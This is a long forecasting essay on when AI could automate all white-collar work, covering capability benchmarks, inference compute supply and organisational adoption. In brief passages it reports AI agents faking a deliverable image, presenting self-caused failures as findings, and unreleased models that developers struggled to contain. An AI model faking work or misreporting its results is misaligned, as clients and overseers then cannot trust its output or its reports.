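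The AI receives the client's brief and files. Trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. They judge each project as a whole, because in early trials some AI work met every item on a checklist and still looked unprofessional. The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to this standard.

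The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, from Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Better software around the models may explain some of the increase. The Center for AI Safety had added a second agent that criticises the first one's work until it approves the work or the budget runs out. It also allowed Fable 5 $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because Fable 5 costs more to run.

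A sixfold rise in nine months is hard to extrapolate. If the score keeps gaining the same number of percentage points each month, it will reach 90% in the autumn of 2030. If the odds of success keep growing by the same factor, it will get there around the start of 2028. Both projections fit the same two scores, and there is too little data to choose between them.

The projects are also an unusual sample of white-collar work. One is to make a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, which is little like auditing or contract law. The low scores may therefore understate what AI can do in an ordinary office. But Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that required interaction with people, which is a necessary part of office work.

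AI does much better on smaller assignments. In OpenAI's GDPval, industry experts compare its output with a professional's on tasks from a range of occupations. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues described models as near human parity on such work, including writing, web search and administration, but the best agent then could complete only 2.5% of the projects they tested. A good score on separate assignments is evidently a poor guide to whether AI can take a project from brief to finished product.

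In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy. Their own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in areas where they expect powerful models to matter most, such as chip design, finance and law, and leaves out government and real estate. This selection is reasonable for comparing the newest models, but GDPval's approach is better suited to forecasting all white-collar work, because such a forecast has to include civil servants and estate agents.

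Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the test in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, experiment design, short research reports, interactive data tools and research on AI data centres. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much context as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task, without human help.

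Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the quality criteria. The MIT study's 65% measured something different. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output length so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

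A model can meet most of a task's criteria and still be far from finishing the job. If a task had 20 criteria and the model had an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it would meet all of them about once in 5,500 attempts. To succeed half the time, it would need about a 97% chance on each one. Real failures tend to occur together, which makes complete success more likely than if they were independent, but the average score is still a poor guide to how often a model meets every criterion.

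*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met the standard for employees, including the two in the title, which had the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. This result is not quite as negative as it sounds, because models will keep failing a test that drops the tasks they have mastered, until no tasks are left. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step.

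### Why the last few percent take so long

A forecast of when AI could do all white-collar work depends on the few hardest tasks, for which tests provide the least evidence. Tasks can be hard because they have many steps. Suppose closing a company's monthly accounts takes 100 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete the job only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed 90% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time, it could make only about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

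These figures assume that the AI never corrects its mistakes. If it corrected nine out of ten, a 99% success rate per step would be as good as 99.9%. The Center for AI Safety's critic agent works this way, and it improved the results. But a checker often has the same weaknesses as the AI it checks. The Center's automated judge accepted 18% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6%. GPT-5.5 had faked one architectural image with an image generator, and only someone who opened the 3D model would have seen that the two didn't match.

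Other failures come from missing skills rather than project length. On the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as projects got longer. Models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a real-time video game. Greater reliability would not fix these failures, though one new skill might make many projects possible at once.

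Tacit knowledge, which experienced workers have but nobody has written down, is harder to test. For example, an accountant may know which supplier's invoices need a second look. METR's tasks are self-contained, the MIT prompts included all the necessary information, and Epoch gave its models only what a new employee would get. Even perfect scores on all these tests would not show that AI could replace someone with ten years in the job.

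People acquire tacit knowledge by working and getting feedback. The models in Epoch's test had only one attempt, but they also had trouble learning from the examples they were given at the start. Fable 5.1 received many samples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. If developers find a good way for AI to keep learning on the job, it could pick up tacit knowledge much as a new employee does, and this obstacle might disappear suddenly.

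A 99% standard may also be stricter than the one people meet. When ErnestScribbler included failed human attempts, METR's horizons rose by between 28% and 47%, because the times from successful attempts alone had made the tasks look easier than they were. AI could match professionals and still make mistakes, as long as those mistakes were no more damaging and no harder to spot than theirs. A forecaster who requires AI to be nearly perfect is therefore predicting a later date than the one when AI reaches human-level performance.

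### Recent progress and current forecasts

Despite these obstacles, AI has sometimes improved faster than well-informed forecasters expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance of it being under about 40. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours within weeks, and by early March Cotra considered her prediction much too conservative. But the forecast was about software, where automatic scoring makes training easier, and progress there may not carry over to work that depends on judgment.

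Extending the trends gives 90% success on the MIT tasks in about 2029 and on freelance projects between 2028 and 2030. For 99% success, METR's curve gives 2029 to 2032 for a month-long software task, and the MIT trend gives about 2035 for a much wider range of shorter tasks. All of these dates assume that progress continues at roughly its recent pace. AI that speeds up AI research could bring them forward.

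Some experts expect important thresholds sooner. On 25 November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50% and provisionally estimated it at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg has used the term for an AI that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. That is a lower standard than matching professionals at their own work, because a typical person can't draft a merger agreement or audit a bank.

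In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) thinks that AI is already "almost" AGI, which he defines as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. This definition sets a high standard of quality but leaves out interaction with other people. Mollick also notes that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

*METR Time Horizons* gives a median of three years to AGI, roughly 2029, based on the recent tenfold annual growth. Hong and colleagues describe an earlier test in which AI failed every task that Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave it from his own job. Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. Alexander's median for AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs is 2034, several years later than Legg's date, but his threshold is much higher because AI would have to handle whole jobs.

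The capability distribution in the three-part model should therefore depend on the end point. If AI only has to do most white-collar tasks acceptably, a median before 2030 fits both the test results and Legg's forecast. For 90% of whole jobs, the evidence is consistent with dates from the late 2020s to well into the 2030s. For all white-collar work, a forecaster should put a substantial probability on dates after 2035 and some on AI never being able to do it all, because none of these tests covers the work AI is likely to learn to do last.

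## The compute requirement: when there is enough hardware to run it

A forecaster estimates the compute date by multiplying the hours of white-collar work by the computing power or memory that AI uses per hour of work, then comparing the result with the chips available for inference. The hours are fairly easy to count, but the other two quantities are so uncertain that plausible values can lead to either a large surplus of hardware or a severe shortage.

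### Epoch AI's count of agents

Li and Bye start with high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to feed data to the processor quickly. Its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. From projected memory shipments for 2025 through 2027, Li and Bye calculate how many chips manufacturers could produce, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's GB300. They then multiply that number by how many agents one GB300 can run at once.

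The result is about 30 to 170 million agents running at once on frontier models, the most capable ones, according to Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*. At 168 hours a week against an employee's 40, each agent supplies the hours of 4.2 employees, and together they would supply the hours of about 140 to 720 million. (Dividing those figures by 4.2 gives a less rounded range of 33 to 171 million agents.)

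The number of agents that the chips could run depends heavily on the model. For Claude Fable 5, it is an estimated 30 to 60 million. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model that anyone can download, and those agents would work as many hours as 8 billion employees.

A benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis measures how many agents a system can run while giving each a minimum speed. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, that minimum is 20, 60 or 180 tokens per second. (A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of a word.) Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300, compared with 1.4 for the older H200. If Epoch used a similar figure, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million chips, and each of those chips could run only one to five frontier agents.

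Even the low end of the frontier range exceeds the 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. A common round figure for knowledge workers worldwide is one billion. There would be fewer frontier agents than that, but there could be eight times as many DeepSeek agents.

### How much computation an hour of work takes

These comparisons treat an hour of an agent's time as equal to an hour of an employee's. In 2025, Epoch AI tried a different approach, dividing the number of tokens that OpenAI's hardware could produce by the number that a day of human work would take.

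Epoch estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for inference, enough for GPT-5 to generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on the number of messages that people exchange with ChatGPT, was about 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion.

Estimating how many tokens equal a day of human work was harder. People think at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's hardware equivalent to 80 million workers. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. At that rate, a working day would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and the same hardware would be equivalent to only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch's combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000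 to about 300 million.

The same figures provide a check on the agent count. At 20 tokens per second, an agent produces 72,000 tokens an hour. It would do an hour of human work in 25 minutes by the thinking-speed measure, but would need between 1.4 and 14 hours by the software measure. Running the agent faster would shorten the wait but save little hardware, because a faster agent takes up more of the chip.

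The hardware required also depends on the kind of work. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blog post from March, estimates that the world's compute can support only 6.8 million digital employees, but that they could write code and documents as fast as 68 to 680 million people. In ordinary desktop software, with its menus and loading times, agents are no faster than people and take 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. A forecaster who uses one conversion rate for all white-collar work therefore probably overestimates the hardware needed for writing and underestimates the hardware needed for operating desktop software.

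### Fewer chips and more agents per job

Some of the chips that manufacturers ship won't be available for office work. Epoch AI notes in its chip memory data that operators install chips some time after shipment and may never install some of them, while older chips wear out or become obsolete. Developers also need chips for training and experiments, and OpenAI used only about 44% of its compute for inference in 2025. Most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier models, according to a separate Epoch AI analysis. If frontier developers had half of the world's compute and used 44% of it for inference, 22% of the world's compute would go to running their models.

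Li and Bye assume 20% when they estimate revenue, though they call this conservative. The table applies the same 20% to the number of workers and assumes that each hour of human work takes five agent-hours. It could take that many because the agent is slow, has to start again, or needs other agents to check its work.

| Assumptions | Full-time employees matched by frontier agents | Full-time employees matched by DeepSeek V4 Pro agents |
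|---|---|---|
| All chips, one agent-hour per working hour | 140–720 million | 8 billion |
| 20% of chips, one agent-hour per working hour | 28–144 million | 1.6 billion |
| 20% of chips, five agent-hours per working hour | 6–29 million | 320 million |

In the last row, frontier agents could do at most 29% of American knowledge work and about 3% of the world's. DeepSeek agents, if they were capable enough, could still do all of the American work and about a third of the world's. Neither adjustment is extreme, but together they reduce the agent workforce by a factor of 25.

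The cost also has to be acceptable. At current prices, Li and Bye calculate, using 20% of the compute for paying customers would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The top of that range is twice the bottom, as it is for the 30 to 60 million agents on Claude Fable 5. If the revenue estimate is for that model, each agent would cost its users more than $400,000 a year, or roughly $50 for every hour it runs. That is cheap if an agent-hour replaces an hour of a lawyer's time. If the work takes five agent-hours, it costs $250, which is more than almost any office worker earns in an hour. (One forecast for 2043, which a later section examines, requires AI to cost no more than $25 an hour.)

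### Falling prices and growing capacity

These prices fall quickly. According to Stewart, David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance fell by about 47% per quarter over the past three years, or about 13-fold a year. That is four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing fell and 18 times as fast as the price of lithium batteries fell. The rate depends on the level of performance, though, and Epoch AI has elsewhere given a range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

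If prices fall 13-fold a year, work that costs $250 an hour today would cost about $19 in a year and $1.50 in two years. This decline applies to performance that AI has already reached. The newest model can stay expensive while last year's gets much cheaper, so the forecast depends on the price of the first model that can do the job.

Better hardware explains only part of the decline. Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its 2016 P100, according to Epoch AI, an improvement of about 50% a year. Most of the rest must come from smaller models that perform as well as older, larger ones and from more efficient software.

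The number of agents that the world's chips can run is also rising faster than their raw computing power. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for agent workloads grew 4.6-fold while computing power, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold. Li's measure of capacity also includes memory and communication between chips, which matter more for agents than operations per second. At 4.6-fold a year, capacity would make up the 25-fold reduction in the table in about two years.

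Growth in total AI computing power may slow. The total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief* that the amount manufacturers add each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about 6-fold in 2023. If additions keep growing at 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will eventually slow to the same rate.

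### Whether demand will outrun supply

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's newest chips could produce. It assumes that all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia sold by the end of 2025 run Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot that scores about as high as GPT-5 on Epoch's capability index. These chips account for about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

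The more input the model has to process, the fewer output tokens the chips could produce. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, they could produce 20 billion output tokens per second. With 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical of an agent writing code, they could produce 6 billion per second, and with 128,000 they could produce 500 million.

Memory is the main reason for this 40-fold drop. A server stores intermediate results for every token the model has read to avoid processing the text again, and it has to read through those results to generate each new token. Kimi K2.6 needs about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, so 128,000 tokens would take about 4.5 gigabytes. A rack of 72 GB300 chips has 20.7 terabytes of memory, and the model takes up half a terabyte. At most about 4,500 sessions of this length would fit, or some 60 per chip, and the speed of the memory lowers the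 number further.

Agents tend to have long sessions. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis explains that each step an agent takes adds to the text it must keep in memory, until nearly all of its input is text it has already read. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents use 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many models, compared with 1.4 trillion for people.

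Epoch expects the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens processed has been growing about 10-fold a year, both at Google and across all providers. If supply and demand started out equal and both trends continued, demand would be almost nine times supply after two years.

Those growth rates are hard to compare, however. Google can process only as many tokens as its hardware can handle, so use cannot grow faster than capacity for long. Use has probably grown faster than capacity because companies had spare chips and switched to smaller models. Epoch doesn't know how large the models behind these figures are, and the figures don't measure how much people would use at a fixed price.

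Heavy users provide some further evidence. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used tokens at these rates, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The top of that range is eight times what the chips could supply for long sessions, and software engineers are only a small part of the white-collar workforce.

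Demand is still growing rapidly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, has recently doubled about every month. If hardware falls behind demand, Epoch expects large models to become more expensive and most users to switch to smaller ones. Anthropic has already reduced what customers can use at peak times.

### Ryan Greenblatt's argument about the first expert AIs

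Many older forecasts assumed that hardware would be plentiful once AI was good enough, because training a frontier model takes so much computation that the same chips could then run tens or hundreds of millions of copies. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued at the end of 2024 in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* that this assumption might no longer hold. Developers had found that models do better when they spend more computation on each task, for example by reasoning for longer. AI might therefore first match top experts at a very high cost per task, and there would be enough chips for only a few such systems.

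In Greenblatt's example, the first AI to match top experts costs ten times as much as they do. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute in 2024, or $570,000 an hour. If spending tripled every year, it would reach $15 million an hour after three years. If a human expert costs $300 an hour, the equivalent AI work would cost $3,000, so that budget would buy 5,000 expert-hours of work every hour. Because AI works about four times as many hours as a person, this would equal the work of about 20,000 human experts.

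The spending assumption has held up well. An hourly cost of $15 million is about $131 billion a year. According to Epoch's data insights, Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year. At that rate, its spending would reach Greenblatt's figure in mid-2027, slightly ahead of schedule.

The uncertain part is how much inference expert work will require. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human thinking speed, equal to 50 million people thinking at normal speed. Greenblatt's example, for about the same date, gives a number 2,500 times smaller for all of a company's compute.

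Greenblatt doesn't expect the compute shortage to last long, and considers three months or less plausible. GPT-4o mini was about 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 and roughly as capable, which implies that efficiency improved about 20-fold per year. If AI sped up AI research, the gain might be 50-fold, and the same hardware that ran 20,000 AI experts could run a million within a year.

A million AI researchers would be far more than the AI industry employs today, but they could replace only a small share of office workers. Increasing the number of AI workers from 20,000 to 100 million, the size of the American knowledge workforce, would take a little over two years at 50-fold growth a year and almost three at 20-fold. Most knowledge workers are not top experts, so cheaper systems could do much of their work earlier. Greenblatt also points out that a company might get more from using a little computation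 on many tasks than a lot on a few. His argument therefore applies best to the hardest work, which is also the work that would remain once AI could do 90% of white-collar work.

The Remote Labor Index shows some sign of this pattern. The best model's budget was $150 per project, not far below the $200 a professional charged for the median project.

### Pascual Restrepo's account of wages

So far, the question has been whether there are enough chips. The economist Pascual Restrepo, in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), asks what people would do with the chips they have. In his model, AGI can do every kind of work, but each kind takes a certain amount of compute. For a type of work ω, the total amount done is

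X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω)

where L is the work that people do, Q is the compute that society assigns to the task, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. An infinite α means that AI can't do the task. With AGI, α is finite for everything, but it can still be so high that the chips are more useful elsewhere.

Compute then puts a ceiling on wages. Suppose an AI needs 5 units of compute to do an hour of a contract reviewer's work, and each unit could produce $4 of value elsewhere. Replacing the reviewer costs $20 an hour, so the reviewer can't earn more than that in the long run. If the reviewer is willing to work for $15, it makes sense to leave the job to a person and use the compute elsewhere.

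Restrepo calls work "bottleneck" if the economy could not keep growing without it, and "supplementary" if the economy could grow without expanding it. In his account, AI eventually does all types of bottleneck work, although people may continue to do some of it alongside AI. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human because the pay is too low to justify using compute. His possible examples, mostly white-collar jobs, include design, customer support, judicial work and even academic economics. If he is right, AI might never do all white-collar work, even with AGI and any amount of hardware.

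The model assumes that compute grows without limit and describes only where the economy ends up, so it can't be used to predict when there will be enough hardware. It does imply that if AI could do both programming and routine administration but there were only enough chips for one of them, the chips would probably go to programming, where an hour of work is worth more. Low-paid office work could then be among the last to be automated, even if it was among the first that AI could do.

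### Memory, power and money

Li and Bye's estimate already includes the memory limit, because it starts from memory shipments. It does not include delays in building data centres, which need large amounts of electricity.

Wccftech gives a benchmark result of 61,400 DeepSeek agents per megawatt for the GB300, while Forkast gives 91,507 for the same system and benchmark at 20 tokens per second. At those rates, running 1.9 billion agents would take roughly 21 to 31 gigawatts, and cooling and other equipment could add more. The same chips would use roughly as much power running frontier agents, but could run far fewer of them.

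The hardware to run Epoch's agents is within reach. Epoch AI reported that the world's AI data centres had a combined power capacity in January 2026 comparable to New York State's peak demand, or roughly 30 gigawatts. The agents would need about that much additional power, or somewhat less, since some of the chips were already running by then. That is the capacity of about 19 to 28 data centres like the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, a 1.1-gigawatt site that cost about $35 billion. At that price, that many data centres would cost between $670 billion and $1 trillion.

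Money could become a tighter limit after 2027. The industry's capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch concludes in its analysis of who uses AI compute that building much faster "would require dramatic economic changes". Even at the current pace, if the capacity added each year grows 2.5-fold annually and hardware becomes 1.5 times as cost-effective each year, spending has to grow by about two-thirds a year, which would take it from $1 trillion to more than $4.5 trillion after three years.

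Investors will fund the planned hardware only if customers pay to use it. Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualised revenues of about $105 billion in October 2026. Li and Bye calculate that leading developers' revenues would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if they kept growing fivefold a year. That is a fifth to two-fifths of what the planned hardware could earn at today's prices. Prices will almost certainly fall, which would narrow the gap, but weak demand could stop construction long before the world ran out of memory or electricity, in which case slow adoption would be the cause of a compute shortage.

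### When compute delays automation

Epoch's token figures allow a rough estimate of when there will be enough compute. GPT-5 used 0.8 to 8 million tokens for a working day's worth of software tasks, and Meta's employees already use about 1 million each per day, which is within that range. If all knowledge work falls in the same range, a billion knowledge workers would need 6.6 to 66 billion output tokens per second, spread evenly over the week. The table compares this with the capacity of Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025, assuming that capacity grows 3.4-fold a year and the chips run a model the size of Kimi K2.6.

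| Share of chips available | Input per request | 0.8 million tokens per working day | 8 million tokens per working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25,000 tokens | early 2026 | end of 2027 |
| 20% | 25,000 tokens | spring 2027 | spring 2029 |
| All | 128,000 tokens | early 2028 | end of 2029 |
| 20% | 128,000 tokens | mid-2029 | spring 2031 |

A model at this level can't do all white-collar work, so these dates only show when there would be enough hardware if it could. A more capable system may need more computation, and each tenfold increase adds 1.9 years at this growth rate, or 2.4 years if capacity grows only as fast as raw computing power did in the past year. More efficient models would bring the dates forward. Automating only American knowledge work would take a tenth of the hardware and could happen 1.9 years earlier. The United States also has most of the hardware, having received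 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

Whether the compute requirement delays automation depends on when AI becomes capable of the work. If AI becomes able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs in 2034, Scott Alexander's median, there would be enough hardware in every row of the table. The latest date in the table would move past 2034, to early 2035, only if the system needed about 100 times as much computation and software didn't become more efficient in the meantime.

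If AI could do the work as early as the start of 2028, there would still be too little hardware in five of the eight combinations in the table. The shortage would be worst in Greenblatt's scenario, where the first capable systems cost several times as much as the people they replace. It could last a few months for the most valuable work and two or three years for the rest.

Compute could also become the limit if investment fell. If spending stopped growing, the capacity added each year would increase only as fast as hardware became more cost-effective, about 1.5-fold a year. Once growth in total capacity had slowed to the same rate, closing a tenfold shortfall with hardware alone would take more than five years.

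## The adoption requirement: when organisations hand the work over

Once AI can do the work and there are enough chips to run it, organisations still need time to hand the work over. The developer has to release the model. The organisation then has to buy it, connect it to its own data and software, and reorganise jobs around it. In some professions the law also has to change. These stages partly overlap and take very different lengths of time, from an afternoon for a company to buy a subscription to possibly years for a profession to agree on who is allowed to sign a document.

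### The stages of adoption

Until recently, developers usually sold their best models soon after finishing them, so forecasters had little reason to treat release as a separate stage. That may be changing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, says that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. It also says that the companies have had trouble containing or controlling these models in internal tests, and that employees are now debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all.

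OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even when doing so is costly. AI can already do things that customers can't yet buy. For example, an Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased version of Claude.

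A constant delay between finishing a model and releasing it wouldn't change most forecasts. METR, the Center for AI Safety and other testers mostly measure models that are public or about to be, so their trends already include the delay. But if the delay grew, say from three months to a year, customers would get each new capability nine months later than the trend implies.

Developers could also sell a model's work without releasing the model, for example through the products for business, science and mathematics that Mills mentions. An accounting firm might then be able to buy finished tax returns but not build its own agents. If only two companies withhold their models, the delay ends when a competitor releases one as good. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

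Integration, the work of connecting AI to a firm's data and systems, goes faster in firms that have already done something similar. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, studied whether firms that took up remote work during the pandemic were quicker to adopt generative AI. Because firms that like new technology might do both, Schubert looked at firms under pressure to offer remote work because other local employers were likely to offer it. Among these firms, an extra 10 percentage points of remote hiring in 2021–2022 raised the share of job advertisements mentioning generative AI in 2023–2024 by 0.4 percentage points.

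The likely reason is that remote work had already made firms pay for cloud access, data infrastructure and security, which AI also needs. The effect is small, and job advertisements are better evidence of a firm's official plans than of what its staff do. But it suggests that firms with old systems and scattered records will take longer than average to adopt AI, and a forecast for all white-collar work has to include that extra time.

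The firm must then reorganise its work, because it gains little if AI speeds up one step and the work then waits for a person at the next. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), a report from the consultancy McKinsey's research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, found in its case studies that the largest gains came from redesigning entire workflows. Such a redesign means changing job descriptions, budgets and responsibilities, which employees and managers may resist.

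Legal permission affects fewer jobs but could delay the automation of some of them for a long time. About 10% of US occupations require at least one legally mandated skill, according to Yee and colleagues, mostly in healthcare, law and public services. Kapoor and colleagues give bans on AI legal advice as an example of rules that preserve the status quo. A forecaster can almost ignore such rules when estimating when half of white-collar work will be automated, but the date for all of it could depend on how long the slowest legislature takes to change them.

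Firms don't have to repeat every stage of adoption for each new model. A firm that already lets an agent read its files and send invoices can replace the underlying model quickly. If most firms have integrated AI by the time it can do whole jobs, the remaining delay will come mainly from reorganisation and law, and could be much shorter than the time firms first needed to adopt AI.

### S-shaped adoption and the Bass formula

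Adoption of a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. A few organisations start early, others copy them in growing numbers, and the last holdouts take a long time to follow. In 1969 the marketing researcher Frank Bass described this curve with two numbers. The first, p, is the rate at which organisations adopt on their own initiative. The second, q, is the strength of imitation, or how much the holdouts respond to the share that has already adopted. If F(t) is the share that has adopted after t years, the holdouts adopt at a yearly rate of

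p + q F(t)

Solving this for F gives

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) e^(−(p+q)t))

Typical textbook values are p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. At these values, organisations that have not yet adopted do so at a rate of 3% a year at the start, 22% when half have adopted, and almost 41% near the end. The table compares these values with two faster cases, one where organisations are three times as likely to adopt on their own initiative and one where imitation is twice as strong.

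| | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Years to 99% | From 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook values | 6.6 | 11.8 | 17.6 | 11.0 |
| Three times the initiative (p = 0.09) | 3.9 | 8.2 | 13.3 | 9.4 |
| Twice the imitation (q = 0.76) | 4.2 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 5.8 |

With the textbook values, adoption takes 11 years to go from half of organisations to 99%, which is counted here as "all". The curve never reaches 100%, because even at the end only about a third of the remaining holdouts adopt each year. More initiative brings the halfway point forward but does little to speed up the last organisations. Stronger imitation speeds them up much more, so a forecaster who expects rapid automation of all white-collar work has to explain why the holdouts would adopt quickly, and competition is one possible reason.

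The formula probably makes the last stage of adoption look too easy. It treats all holdouts as equally likely to follow, whereas the last ones may have a specific obstacle, such as a law or a 40-year-old database. F is also a share of only the organisations that will eventually adopt. If 5% never do, the 99% in the table is about 94% of all organisations. An organisation also counts as an adopter from its first use, even if it hands over only a fraction of its work.

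### How long earlier technologies took

Yee and colleagues note that electricity took more than 30 years to spread, and industrial robots also took decades. Cloud computing is a closer comparison for AI, since firms rent both over the internet. It became widely available in the mid-2000s, yet in 2023 only about 20% of firms relied on it for most of their applications. The textbook Bass curve would have reached almost 99% by then.

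Cloud adoption looks so slow partly because it is defined strictly. Far more than a fifth of companies used the cloud for something, but moving most of their applications meant replacing systems that still worked. A forecast of white-collar automation needs a similarly strict definition of adoption, because it depends on how much work organisations hand over.

Generative AI has spread much faster by the looser measure of how many people use it. Research cited in Chicago Booth Review found that people adopted it faster than any other technology with comparable modern data, including the personal computer and the internet. About 40% of US adults used it within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% within three years for the PC.

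The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute that comparison in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). Anyone with a browser could try a chatbot without buying something as expensive as a PC. Most people also used AI so rarely in August 2024 that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. They argue that generative AI may have spread more slowly than the PC did when measured by hours of use.

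Scott Alexander points out that AI, unlike these earlier technologies, could help install itself. An agent might ask the staff how they process invoices, rewrite the accounting software and then train everyone to use it.

How much AI can speed up adoption depends on which stage is slow. Suppose a bank needs one year to choose a supplier and check its security, three years to integrate the system and three to reorganise its departments. If AI made integration ten times as fast, the total would fall from seven years to 4.3. To get below two years, the bank would also have to reorganise much faster. AI could draft the reorganisation plans in a day, but managers, unions and regulators would still need time to agree to them.

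### How much organisations use AI now

The longest-running official data on American firms come from the US Census Bureau. It surveys 1.2 million businesses in rotation, 200,000 every two weeks, so each business answers once every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In September 2023, 3.7% of businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the figure was about 10% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Bureau then broadened the question to cover AI use in any business function, and the figure rose to about 18%. A chart that joins the two series would show a surge in adoption caused by the new wording.

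On the broader question, AI use rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026. These figures come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the data by the consultancy Kent Applied. The increase took about ten and a half months, compared with about ten on the textbook Bass curve. If businesses kept following the curve, half would be using AI in early 2029, 90% in the spring of 2034 and 99% in 2040.

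Two surveys aren't enough to establish that businesses are on this curve, though. Under the older, narrower question, the share of businesses reporting AI use took about two years to rise from 3.7% to 10%, compared with 15 months on the textbook curve. The Bureau also counts a two-person shop and a large bank as one business each. Averaged over six surveys, 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI in October 2026, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49, so the share of employees who work for a firm that uses AI is higher than the share of firms that use it.

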